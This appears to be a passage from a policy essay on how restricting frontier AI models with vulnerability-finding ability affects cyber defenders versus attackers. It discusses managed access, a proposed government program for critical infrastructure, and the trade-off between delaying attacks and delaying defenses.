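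Ee and Kraprayoon illustrate this with China's response to Covid-19. After the first lockdowns, China kept the virus out for about two years, and people could travel freely inside the country. But its vaccines were less potent than the mRNA vaccines used in the West, and too few elderly people took them. The success of the restrictions hid how little protection people had, and a wave of deaths followed when the government ended its "zero Covid" policy.

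Defenders made better use of the months after Mythos Preview. Large software makers repaired their own products, but most of the exposed Rockwell devices stayed online. Forecasts may also have led some organizations to think they had longer than they did. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to build comparable models within six to 12 months. Z.ai published one within five months of Anthropic's announcement, and a single open model is enough to end a restriction.

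Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to run an Operation Warp Speed for cyber defense. Officials would first choose whom to help, starting with services such as water and power, and with software that many sectors share. Developers, national laboratories and operators would then turn general models into tools that a hospital or utility can run, and test them on simulated copies of its systems. ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching tools for hospitals. Finally, engineers would work inside the organizations that can't install such tools themselves.

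The last part addresses the shortage of people, which held back small utilities in 2026 more than a shortage of models did. But training people could take years, so a program that began on the day of a restriction would help mostly in later windows.

### Restrictions that slow defenders

A restriction can also take tools away from the people it is supposed to help. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if developers train models to be useless at finding software flaws, defenders lose the models while determined attackers build their own. In a later essay, they cite fuzzers, programs that search for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that no human can match, and anyone can download them. They became standard defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers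 do.

Managed access reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because someone has to choose which defenders get access. Glasswing's first partners were mostly large US companies. A broader restriction can do more damage. The US directive of June 2026 cut foreign nationals off from Mythos whether they were attackers or defenders, though the government has since lifted it, as SC Media notes.

On this curve, a restriction that delays attackers by six months and sets the rollout of defenses back by two has the same effect on later harm as a four-month delay that doesn't slow defenders. If it sets the rollout back by six months, it only postpones the harm, and any longer setback increases total harm. Setbacks this long are most likely in software repair, because defenders there want the same model that attackers do. Restrictions hardly slow a technician fitting a gateway at a pumping station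 or a school buying air filters, because neither needs a frontier model.
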